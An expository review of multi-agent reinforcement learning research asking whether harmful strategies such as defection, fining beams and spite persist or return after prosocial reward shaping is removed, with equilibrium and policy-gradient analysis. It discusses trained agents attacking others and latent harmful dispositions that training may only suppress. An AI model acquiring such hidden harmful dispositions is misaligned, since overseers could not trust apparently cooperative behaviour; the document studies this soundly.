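# Whether harmful strategies persist after prosocial reward shaping is removed

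## Prosocial reward shaping and the ways of removing it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training then makes actions that lead to more reward more frequent. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. The goal of training is a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time.

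Things get harder when several agents learn in the same world, because each agent's reward depends on what the others do. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of setting: common-reward, where all agents receive the same reward; zero-sum, where one agent's gain is another's loss; and mixed-motive, where agents have separate rewards that partly agree and partly conflict. Many mixed-motive settings contain a social dilemma, in which temptation or fear can lead each agent to act in a way that leaves all of them worse off. Agents that learn only from their own reward tend to end up with this worse outcome.

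An agent's extrinsic reward is the payoff it gets from the game itself, and an intrinsic reward is one that the designer adds during training. Prosocial reward shaping adds an intrinsic reward that depends on other agents' payoffs or on fairness, and agents trained with it often learn to cooperate. Computing this reward requires knowing what the other agents earn. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) point out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that this information is available in simulation but rarely outside it. Agents trained with a prosocial reward may therefore have to act, or keep learning, without one. Training may have removed their harmful skills and inclinations, or it may only have suppressed them, in which case attack and exploitation could return quickly.

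### Three small games

The simplest social dilemmas have two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Four letters describe the payoffs. R is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P what each gets when both defect. When one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator S (the sucker's payoff). Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, require that R exceed P, S and the average of T and S, and that the players have some reason to defect. That reason can be greed, measured by T − R, or fear of being exploited, measured by P − S. They hold R at 3 and P at 1 and vary the other two payoffs:

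| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff regardless of what the partner does. In Chicken, it does so only against a cooperator, because two defectors hurt each other. In the Stag Hunt, a player does best by matching its partner, so the only reason to defect is doubt about whether the partner will cooperate.

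These games are easy to analyse, but we can learn little from them about lost skills. Each learner in Baumann and colleagues' work consists of a single adjustable number that sets the probability of cooperating. Defecting takes no skill, so an agent that stops defecting can hardly have forgotten how to do it.

### Two shaping rewards

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, train an agent on a mixture of its own payoff and its partner's. With w for the partner's share, agent i receives

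$$U_i = (1-w)\,r_i + w\,r_j$$

where r is the extrinsic payoff. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, at w = 0.5 it weighs both payoffs equally, and at w = 1 it is selfless. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with w = 0.5. Defecting against a cooperator brings 4 to the agent and 0 to its partner, which the formula turns into 2, while cooperating brings 3 to both and remains worth 3. Against a defector, cooperation is worth 2 (half of the partner's 4) and defection 1. Cooperation is now the better choice in either case, and this holds for any w above one quarter. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) turns the same idea round and defines a game's self-interest level as the largest part of its own reward that each agent can keep while all still prefer to cooperate. For this Prisoner's Dilemma the level is three quarters.

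The other common shaping reward is inequity aversion, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took over from behavioural economics. For N agents the formula is

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i$$

with

$$B_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\,r_j>r_i}(r_j-r_i), \qquad A_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\,r_j<r_i}(r_i-r_j)$$

B adds up how far agent i is behind each agent that earns more, A adds up how far it is ahead of each agent that earns less, and both sums are divided by the number of other agents.

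The α term penalises an agent for earning less than others and the β term penalises it for earning more; Hughes and colleagues loosely compare them to envy and guilt. Suppose again that one player defects against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the payoffs are 4 and 0. The β term weakens greed, because with β = 0.5 the defector loses half its lead of 4 and is left with 2, less than the 3 it would have had from mutual cooperation. The α term makes the fear of exploitation much worse. With α = 5, the cooperator's utility falls to −20, whereas defecting as well would have given it 1.

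Rearranging the formula for two agents shows the difference more clearly. The agent that is ahead receives (1 − β) times its own payoff plus β times its partner's, which is exactly reward sharing with w = β. The agent that is behind receives (1 + α) times its own payoff minus α times its partner's, so it gains α points for every point its partner loses. A reward intended to promote fairness therefore gives the agent that is behind a direct incentive to harm its partner.

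In games that last many steps, agents receive rewards at different times, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which older rewards count for progressively less, and let every agent observe all the totals.

### What the shaped agents learned

Hughes and colleagues tested inequity aversion in two grid worlds, each with five agents and apples worth 1 point apiece. In Cleanup, waste builds up in an aquifer that feeds an orchard, and apples stop growing unless an agent leaves the orchard to clean, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, agents can fine each other with a beam. When a beam hits, the agent that fired it loses 1 point and the target loses 50, but there is no penalty for a miss.

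Agents trained on extrinsic reward alone did badly in both games. In Cleanup, aversion to earning more than others solved the problem, and groups of five settled into having two agents clean regularly. Aversion to earning less had no such benefit. In Harvest, aversion to earning more helped a little, while aversion to earning less helped a great deal, even when only one of the five agents had it. The benefit disappeared when the experimenters delayed the intrinsic reward.

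In Harvest, the agents averse to earning less than others used the beam. According to Hughes and colleagues, a single such agent could keep the apples growing by fining the over-harvesters, but the group lost "huge amounts of collective resource" to fines, as shown by the gap between apples eaten and points earned. The beam attracts these agents because hitting a richer agent can raise their own utility. For example, if one agent has 2 points and another has 10, the poorer agent's utility is −38 with α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. If it fires and hits, it has 1 point and its target has −40, and its utility rises to about −1. Under reward sharing with w = 0.5, the same shot would lower its utility from 6 to −19.5.

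In a side experiment, two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples, and the poorer one could press a button that removed all the other's uncollected apples. Pressing the button earned it no extrinsic reward. Selfish agents didn't press it, but agents averse to earning less than others did. So not every agent trained with a prosocial reward loses its ability to attack. In Harvest, the shaping reward itself kept such an agent practicing attacks, since an agent that polices others must learn to approach and hit them.

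The effect also occurs with shaping rewards other than inequity aversion. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, ran a version of Harvest with ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5, and a beam that removes its target from the game for 25 steps. One of their shaping rewards penalised agents for departing from equal earnings. Low and high earners fired about equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game, so Demir and colleagues infer that the low earners were targeting them. This difference in time out disappeared when the reward instead compared each agent's earnings with its own possible range. Plain inequity aversion caused a different problem in the same game, where the low earners were heavily penalised for being behind and stopped moving altogether.

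A shaping reward need not produce attackers. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a share of the other's reward with a preference for equality and found that their agents tended not to punish free riders, which they count as a limitation of the method. In their two-player Cleanup, all agents soon stopped firing, including the selfish ones. The extrinsic reward would lead one to expect this, because an agent loses a point when it fires the fining beam and gains nothing directly. Removing the α term from the policing agents in Harvest might therefore make them *less* aggressive. In contrast, the beam used by Demir and colleagues removes a competitor for the apples, and their selfish agents fired it freely. The behavior that returns after shaping is removed thus depends in good part on which actions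 the remaining reward favors.

### Three meanings of removal

Researchers can take a shaping reward away in three quite different ways, and the results answer different questions.

Experimenters can switch learning off and observe the trained agent in a frozen-policy test. Reward influences a policy only through training, so once training has stopped, removing the shaping reward does not change the network's action probabilities for the same observations. Good behavior in this test shows what the agent learned during training, but not how it would behave after further learning. The agents of Hughes and colleagues observe everyone's running total of rewards, so withholding those totals along with the shaping reward also changes the agents' input. The policies of Mohamed and colleagues avoid this problem because each acts on its own observation of the game.

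Alternatively, the shaping reward can be withdrawn while training continues. The outcome then depends on the reward that remains. With extrinsic reward alone, the agent in the calculation above has no immediate reason to fire its beam, because a hit takes it from 2 points to 1. If the new reward is instead zero-sum, the agent's own points minus the other's, a hit raises its reward from −8 to 41, and any competent learner will eventually discover this. Because attacks are expected after a switch to zero-sum reward, the informative measure is the return time, the amount of further training before attacks reach a stated level. Baumann and colleagues ran a withdrawal experiment that left players with only their own game rewards. An outside planner gave extra rewards and punishments, then stopped while the players continued learning. Whether cooperation can survive this withdrawal depends first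 on the equilibria of the remaining game.

In the remaining case, the reward can stay the same while the agent meets new partners, takes on a new role or, if it is a language model, receives new instructions. Du and colleagues list cooperation with unfamiliar partners among the field's open problems, since an agent has to reciprocate with willing partners and still resist exploitation by others. Hughes and colleagues found that agents averse to earning more than others were "quite exploitable" and that cooperation required the whole group to share the aversion. New partners can also bring out harmful behavior that never appeared in training. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, an essay by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, gives the example of agents that cooperate because each would punish any defection forever. While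 they all cooperate, none of them carries out the punishment, so training does not make it less harsh, and the first defector they meet would trigger it.

### Skill, disposition and kinds of harm

An agent in Harvest that never fires its beam may be unable to hit anything. It may instead aim well but have no tendency to fire in any situation it meets, or it may be ready to fire as soon as it falls behind. These agents behave the same now but differ in skill or disposition. Skill is what an agent can do when its reward or situation gives it reason to, and disposition is what it tends to do over a given range of situations. An experimenter can learn about disposition by varying the situation with learning switched off. Skill is harder to measure, because a capable agent may have no reason to show what it can do. One way is to reward the harmful act and see how much faster the agent learns it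 than an untrained agent would, a difference known as the relearning saving.

"Harmful" can refer to defection, harm used as a means, or spite. Defection is the uncooperative action in a social dilemma, and it may hurt others without aiming to, as when an agent strips an apple patch in Harvest to get the apples. An agent can also use harm as a means, for example by firing at a rival to have the patch to itself or fining an over-harvester to deter it. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines spite as "a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions", where "terminal" means that the agent values the frustration for its own sake. This definition includes vengefulness and a wish to harm members of a particular group, but not punishing a norm violation for the sake of its effects.

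The agents that pressed the button to destroy a richer neighbour's apples gained no extrinsic reward by it, but the α term rewarded them for closing the gap, and pressing the button was an effective way to do that. Their behaviour under the shaping reward therefore cannot settle whether harm had become a goal in its own right. Continuing to train them without that reward gives better evidence. If an agent still destroyed apples long after the reward was removed, spite would be a more plausible description, although a habit that training had not yet eliminated would look much the same for a while.

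### Traces of early training

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects preferences to persist more than other parts of an agent's policy, because agents will generally act to preserve them. If a system's final goals are highly path-dependent, the rough motivations it acquires early in training at some point settle into a stable goal. Training that made those motivations less spiteful could then do some good even if developers later failed to give the system the goals they intended. For that to work, developers would have to predict which motivations a training process induces and what goal they will turn into. If final goals are not very path-dependent, they reflect the training objective and the network's general tendencies, and the effects of an early prosocial phase should disappear once another reward replaces it.

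The essay leaves open which of these accounts is right. The group's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions experiments, not yet published at the time, on how goals represented early in training affect later behaviour, and on whether training in constant-sum games, where players divide a fixed total, generalises to spite.

The order of learning also determines whether attacks after the shaping stops are a return to old behaviour. An agent that learned to attack before it received a prosocial reward can recover that skill. But an agent shaped from its first step may never have learned to harm effectively, so if it attacks later, it is acquiring the skill for the first time. According to Hughes and colleagues, such an agent might stay cooperative for a while because it has to discover defection by exploring, and a clumsy defector may earn less than a practised cooperator.

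In practice these two histories are hard to separate. Wei and colleagues report that freshly initialised agents in Cleanup, whatever their reward, often fired the punishing beam because they were acting at random, and then quickly learned not to. So even an agent shaped from the start has fired the beam many times, though it has never learned to profit from it. In Harvest, such an agent may also have learned to defect, since Hughes and colleagues think agents there learn defection first, whereas in Cleanup they learn cooperation first. Starting the shaping reward on the first step therefore does not guarantee agents with no history of harm, and an experimenter who wants such agents would have to check the training record from its first episodes.

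## What game theory predicts after the extra reward stops

Researchers may not know what an agent learned during shaping, but they know which reward remains afterwards, and an equilibrium analysis requires little else. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could earn more by changing only its own strategy. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that if independently learning agents settle on deterministic strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Cooperation can therefore last after the shaping reward stops if it is an equilibrium of the remaining game. If it is not, some agent can earn more by abandoning it, and further training should eventually lead that agent to do so.

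A dominant strategy meets a stricter condition, because it is a player's best choice no matter what the others do.

### The three games without their shaping reward

Suppose each player receives (1 − w) times its own payoff plus w times its partner's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth R and defecting is worth (1 − w)T + wS, so cooperating is better when

$$w > \frac{T-R}{T-S}$$

Against a defector, cooperating is worth (1 − w)S + wT and defecting is worth P, so cooperating is better when

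$$w > \frac{P-S}{T-S}$$

The numerators are greed and fear, as defined earlier. Cooperation is dominant once w exceeds both thresholds.

| Game | w needed to overcome greed | w needed to overcome fear | Equilibria at w = 0 (without randomising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1/4 | 1/4 | both defect |
| Chicken | 1/3 | none needed | one cooperates, the other defects |
| Stag Hunt | none needed | 1/2 | both cooperate, or both defect |

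In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation remains dominant when w falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Defection is dominant whenever w is below 0.25, including at w = 0. Agents that keep learning on their own payoffs should therefore go back to defecting.

In Chicken, defection should partly return. At w = 0, a player facing a cooperator gets 3.5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Mutual defection isn't one either, because a player facing a defector gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. The game has two equilibria in which one player exploits the other's cooperation, and a third in which each player randomises and cooperates two thirds of the time.

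In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium at w = 0, since a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 instead of 3. Agents that learned to cooperate under the shaping reward therefore have no reason to stop. The results of the withdrawal experiment by Baumann and colleagues, described in a later section, match the predictions for all three games.

Once a shaping reward is removed, its type doesn't affect which equilibria exist, although it can affect which one the agents reach. For example, inequity aversion with β = 0.5 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium because a player who cooperates with a defector earns less than the defector. Removing the β term makes defection dominant again, as does removing reward sharing.

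All this assumes that agents cannot base their choices on earlier rounds. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that when they can, players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may sustain cooperation that a single round would not support. Suppose each round counts δ times as much as the one before, and both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A player who defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round, so defecting gains nothing if δ is at least one third. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the agents' history again decides which equilibrium they play. An experimenter therefore needs to know what the agents can remember, as well as their payoffs, to predict what they will do after the extra reward stops.

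### Shaping rewards that leave the equilibria alone

One family of shaping rewards can come and go without changing any equilibrium. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described it for a single agent. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer a goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

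$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over n steps the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If terminal states have potential zero, an episode that ends brings a total of −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected reward shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

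Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several agents. When the other agents' policies are held fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, so the shaping cannot change its best responses. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies that are all best responses to each other, so the shaping cannot change the equilibria either. *ARMS* (2026) uses the same step to show that equilibria also survive any change of reward that preserves each agent's ranking of possible histories. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, showed conversely that if a shaping reward lacks the potential form, there may be a game in which agents reach an equilibrium under shaping that is not an equilibrium without it.

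Prosocial rewards are not potential-based. In a one-round game the players go straight from the starting state to the end, so a potential-based reward is −Φ(s₀) whatever they do. When the other player cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, reward sharing with w = 0.5 takes 2 points from a player who defects and nothing from one who cooperates. The two kinds of reward also differ in longer games. Suppose an agent in Cleanup clears some waste, a neighbour eats the apples that grow, and the waste builds up until the world is back in its earlier state. With γ near 1, a potential-based reward adds up to almost nothing over this loop, while reward sharing rewards the cleaner for the neighbour's apples each time.

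Cooperation can survive the removal of a prosocial reward, as in the Stag Hunt, so each game needs its own analysis. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave a game's equilibria unchanged, which also means it cannot make cooperation stable in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Designers add prosocial rewards to such games to change the equilibria, and removing the rewards restores the old ones.

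Potential-based shaping can still influence which of the existing equilibria a group reaches. Devlin and Kudenko report in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that it can improve the final joint policy of several agents without changing the set of equilibria. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why. Many learners keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the total reward that will follow. Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values already include the potential. Shaping therefore acts like a better initial estimate, which may be enough to lead agents in a Stag Hunt to cooperate.

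A designer can also change the potential during training, for instance by fading it to zero. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this preserves the equilibria as long as the plus and minus terms for each visited state still cancel, but it may speed up or slow down learning in ways the theorem does not determine.

### Prosocial agents in Stag Hunts

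In a Stag Hunt, whether agents keep cooperating after the extra reward stops depends on how confident they have become that their partners will cooperate. Peysakhovich and Lerer analyse a simple model in which each agent believes that its partner will cooperate with probability p. The agent chooses the better action given that belief, then raises p if its partner cooperated and lowers it if its partner defected. Cooperation is the better action when p is above a critical value p\*. Two agents that both start above p\* cooperate, which raises their beliefs and keeps them cooperating, while two that both start below it end up defecting.

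For the Stag Hunt in the table, the critical value under reward sharing is

$$p^* = \tfrac{1}{2} - w$$

for w up to one half. A selfish agent needs to think cooperation at least as likely as defection, whereas an agent with w = 0.3 needs a belief of only 0.2. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the range of starting beliefs that leads to cooperation grows with either player's prosociality, and that a sufficiently prosocial agent can bring a selfish partner along. With w above one half, such an agent cooperates unconditionally, and its partner's belief climbs until it cooperates as well.

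When the shaping reward stops, p\* goes back to one half. Agents that have cooperated for a long time will have beliefs near 1 and should keep cooperating. But suppose two agents with w = 0.3 began with beliefs of 0.25 and had reached only 0.4 when the reward ended. Because their beliefs are below one half, both would now defect, and each defection would lower the other's belief. Removing the reward too early can therefore undo cooperation even in a game where it can survive.

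Cooperation is more fragile when an agent loses more by cooperating with a defector. If S is −2 instead of 0, w has to exceed three quarters before cooperation becomes dominant. After removal, each agent will keep cooperating only if it expects cooperation with a probability above three quarters. A few accidental defections could then start a collapse.

Peysakhovich and Lerer did not test what happens after the extra reward stops, because their prosocial agents remained prosocial throughout. Their experiments show how reliably the shaping brings a group to the good equilibrium. In the two-player matrix game, one prosocial agent did almost as well as two. With five agents in a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone cooperated, but when all five were connected to each other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a game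 where the lowest individual effort set the whole group's return, coordination stayed poor even with five prosocial agents.

Results in the grid-world versions were also mixed. In one, a player could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both players 2 points. Having one prosocial agent helped there, because its partner easily learned to wait once it did. A prosocial agent helped little in a hunting game where the stag chased the nearest agent and hurt anyone who met it alone, because agents exploring at random seldom arrived together. Such a group may never learn to cooperate, in which case it would have no cooperation to maintain after the extra reward stops.

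### How much sharing larger games require

The thresholds for the small games come from a few lines of algebra. For games with many steps and learned policies, Willis, Du and colleagues estimated them by experiment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$R_i' = s\,R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

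For two agents, s is 1 − w. At s = 1/n, every agent receives the group's average. The self-interest level defined earlier is a value of s.

Willis and colleagues first trained agents only on their own rewards, starting with one agent and adding the others one at a time. They then kept training the same policies while lowering s in nine steps, with 9,000 episodes at each step and five independent runs. Their estimate is the largest s for which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured. They began with selfish policies, reasoning that if even these became cooperative, cooperation was probably the only stable outcome at that level of sharing.

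The experiments used three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. Two of them, Commons Harvest and Clean Up, are seven-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup. In Commons Harvest, the group earned 295 on average at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, which puts the self-interest level between these two values. At 0.29, an agent still values its own apple two and a half times as much as any one neighbour's. In Clean Up, the total rose from 4,173 at s = 0.29 to 4,613 at s = 0.25, which puts the self-interest level between 0.25 and 0.29. The evidence for this range is weaker, because the difference had a p-value of 0.06 and was tested against a lenient significance threshold of 0.1.

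Both games therefore require agents to give away around 70 per cent of their rewards or more. Willis and colleagues increased the sharing but never lowered it, so they did not observe what happens when it stops. Some of their other measurements suggest that cooperation would break down. In Commons Harvest, they mixed cooperative and selfish policies in every proportion and found that an agent always earned more with the selfish policy. They compared only two trained policies, and a policy that retaliated against over-harvesters might have changed the result. In a recorded run of Clean Up, one agent only cleaned the river and ate no apples, so all its income came from its share of the others' rewards. If the sharing stopped, this agent would earn nothing until it left the river to eat apples.

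Removing only part of the extra reward might have a different result. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only ever played alone, an s slightly higher than the estimated level also produced cooperation, although more slowly. They warn that a selfish equilibrium may still exist at this higher s. If it does, the same amount of sharing could maintain cooperation in a group that already cooperates but fail to create it in one that doesn't.

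Their third game, Externality Mushrooms, has no self-interest level because it turned out not to be a social dilemma. Five agents choose among several kinds of mushroom, including a red one worth 1 point to the eater and a green one worth 2 points split among everyone, and eating either kind makes more of that kind grow. Eating green mushrooms pays off in the long run even for a selfish agent, since the others later eat the new ones and share the reward. Agents trained from scratch in the full group did not learn this and ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that began alone, when a green mushroom was worth 2 points to its eater instead of 0.4, were more likely to eat green ones, even after the group had grown to five. The temporary incentive here was not a prosocial reward, but the behaviour it encouraged outlasted it, in a game where that behaviour was in each agent's interest anyway.

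### Temporary changes with lasting effects

This pattern, in which a temporary change in incentives causes a lasting change in behaviour, is called hysteresis. The Stag Hunt is a simple example. Two defectors keep defecting at w = 0, start cooperating when w rises above one half, and continue to cooperate when w returns to 0.

Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, produced hysteresis by changing how much agents explore. Their Q-learners choose each action with a probability that depends on its estimated value and on a temperature. Near temperature zero, an agent almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and at very high temperatures it picks at random. At low temperatures, a game with two equilibria has two stable states. As the temperature rises past a critical value, one of them disappears and the agents move to the other, where they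 stay even after the temperature falls again.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, two players do best by choosing the same action. They earn 10 and 2 if both choose the first action, 5 and 4 if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. The first player starts at temperature 1 and chooses the first action only 5 per cent of the time. After its temperature is raised to 5, where only one stable state remains, and returned to 1, it chooses the first action 99.7 per cent of the time. The second player keeps exploring at temperature 2 throughout, so the two do not always match. Their expected total still rises from about 7 to about 9, but the second player's expected earnings fall from more than 3 to about 1.5.

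The method fails to reach the better equilibrium when both players would lose more by deviating alone from the inferior equilibrium than from the better one. This happens in the Stag Hunt with S = −2, where a lone defector loses 1 point and a lone cooperator loses 3. A burst of exploration would turn cooperators into defectors in that game, and they would keep defecting after it ended. A temporary prosocial reward with w above three quarters could instead turn defectors into cooperators who keep cooperating after it is removed. In the Stag Hunt with S = 0, the two losses are equal, a tie that Yang and colleagues set aside.

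*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to a population stuck with a wasteful technology. The technology pays better the more people use it, so nobody gains by switching alone. In one example, 69 per cent of investment is still in the wasteful technology just before the critical temperature and 15 per cent just after it. Once the temperature returns to zero, everyone moves to the efficient alternative. That alternative is also the less risky choice in the model, so the example does not cover the case in which exploration leads to the worse technology.

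Unlike prosocial shaping, neither mechanism favours cooperation over defection. Raising the temperature has the same effect as scaling down all payoffs, as a flat tax does. But with prosocial shaping too, the change can last after the intervention ends only if the remaining game already contains the better equilibrium.

Even a Prisoner's Dilemma can show hysteresis if the intervention ends only partly. Suppose S is −1, so that fear exceeds greed. Defectors then switch to cooperating only if the amount of sharing, w, exceeds two fifths, but cooperators keep cooperating as long as w is above one fifth. At w = 0.3, a group that previously had w = 0.5 can therefore go on cooperating, while a group that has never had w above 0.3 goes on defecting. Below one fifth, both groups should defect.

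Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño (2026), in *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback*, model a related case in which people pay taxes or cheat, and tend to copy whoever is doing better. A fixed share of tax revenue pays for catching cheaters, so widespread cheating weakens enforcement. Hysteresis appears only if this money also changes incentives, for example through fines. It does not appear if police only catch cheaters and make them start paying again, or if the enforcement budget stays the same when revenue falls.

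In one simulation with heavy fines, Meacci and colleagues slowly reduced the share of public wealth spent on enforcement from 6 per cent to 1 per cent, then raised it again. Compliance collapsed at about 2.3 per cent and returned only at about 4.2 per cent. Maintaining compliance can therefore take less enforcement than establishing it. Without any enforcement, however, cheating is the only stable state, so compliance would not last if enforcement stopped entirely.

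The collapse also came late because the population changes slowly near the threshold. At constant budgets, compliance stops being stable at 2.74 per cent, but the budget had fallen well below that before the collapse became visible. Someone who withdraws a prosocial reward step by step could likewise mistake a delayed collapse for stable cooperation. Meacci and colleagues model taxpayers who imitate each other, and they did not fit the parameters to data, so their figures can't be used to estimate the delay for a neural network.

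### What equilibria leave out

An equilibrium describes what is best for an agent to do given what the others do, but not what else the agent is able to do. Under Harvest's own payoff, an agent that can still aim the fining beam has no more reason to fire it than one whose network can no longer hit anything.

After a switch to zero-sum reward, an agent that can still aim might attack almost at once, while one that can't has to learn from the beginning. The new game has the same equilibria for both agents, and these can't be used to estimate how long either agent will take to resume attacking.

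The models in this section also simplify the learner heavily, for example to one belief about its partner or one probability for each action. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that a network's architecture affects which policies it finds easily, and therefore which equilibrium it is likely to reach, but they leave this out of their analysis. The three small games also have no action whose only use is to hurt someone, so they support predictions about defection but not about spite. Predicting spite would require a game in which players can give up some of their own reward to harm others.

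## What learning theory predicts about the speed of return

Agents that keep learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma should go back to defecting after the shaping reward is removed. How long this takes depends on the learning rule and on how firmly the agents are cooperating at that point. Even a learner with only one parameter can take a hundred steps or ten thousand to return to defecting.

### The simplest learner

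Consider an agent that cooperates with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

where θ is the number that training adjusts. At θ = 0 the agent cooperates half the time, and as θ grows p approaches 1 without reaching it. Suppose the shaping reward has just stopped and defecting pays D more than cooperating. (In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, D is 1 whatever the partner does.) The expected reward then falls by D for each unit of p, so its slope with respect to θ is −Dp(1 − p). Gradient ascent changes θ in the direction that raises expected reward. With step size h, each step changes it by

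$$\Delta\theta = -hD\,p(1-p) = -\frac{hD}{2+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}}$$

If the steps are small, we can treat the change as continuous and add up the time the agent spends at each value of θ on its way from the starting value θ₀ down to zero:

$$n \approx \frac{1}{hD}\int_0^{\theta_0}\left(2+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}\right)d\theta = \frac{2\theta_0+e^{\theta_0}-e^{-\theta_0}}{hD}$$

This is the return time to a cooperation rate of one half. For h = 0.1 and D = 1 it comes to:

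| Cooperation when shaping stops | θ₀ | Steps until p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 133 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1,080 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 10,130 |

When the agent is very cooperative, the term e^θ₀ dominates, and it is roughly one divided by the probability of defecting. Making defection ten times rarer therefore makes the return about ten times slower. This happens because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes more certain of its choice.

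Defection stays rare for most of the return. An agent that starts with a 0.999 probability of cooperating spends about 9,050 of its 10,130 steps raising its defection rate from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. After 5,000 steps the rate is still only 0.2 per cent, and an experimenter who stopped there would probably report that cooperation had survived.

The return also takes longer after a longer shaping phase. Reward sharing with w = 0.5 makes cooperation worth 1 point more than defection, the reverse of D. An agent that starts undecided and trains with this reward for N steps needs another N steps after it is removed to get back to one half. With w = 1, cooperation is worth 3 points more, and the return takes 3N steps.

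This agent has no preference that shaping could have changed and no skill to lose, so a nearly deterministic policy alone can cause a slow return. This is a toy model, and its step counts do not reproduce the timing of any published experiment.

### Saturated policies

Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, call a policy sub-optimally saturated when it concentrates its probability on actions that are not the best. One cause they list is a sudden change in the environment after the policy has converged. Withdrawing a shaping reward is such a change.

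The toy model's scaling also holds for softmax policies, which keep one adjustable number per action and convert these numbers into probabilities. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, proved that for any learning rate up to 1 there are starting policies from which gradient ascent cannot escape an inferior action before step

$$t_0 = \frac{C}{\Delta\cdot\pi(a^*)}$$

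Here Δ is the reward gap between the best action and the next best, π(a\*) is the starting probability of the best action, and C is a positive constant. This matches the toy model, with Δ as D and π(a\*) as the probability of defecting. In experiments with six actions and random starting policies, some runs soon settled on the best action and others took many orders of magnitude longer. Larger learning rates and rescaled gradients were not good remedies. However, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), by the same group, proves that exact gradient ascent eventually reaches the best action in problems with finitely many states and actions.

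With three or more actions, an agent can get stuck on the second-best one. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1, 5 and 94 per cent. These actions could represent an effective way of exploiting others, a cruder way, and cooperation. The agent shifts towards the cruder exploitation, which earns nearly as much as the effective kind and starts out more likely, and it needs over 7,000 iterations to escape. The return time therefore depends on which harmful behaviour the experimenter counts. Mei and Osband also analyse an update from Osband's earlier work that gives little weight to rare actions with bad results, and it escapes much faster from the same starting probabilities.

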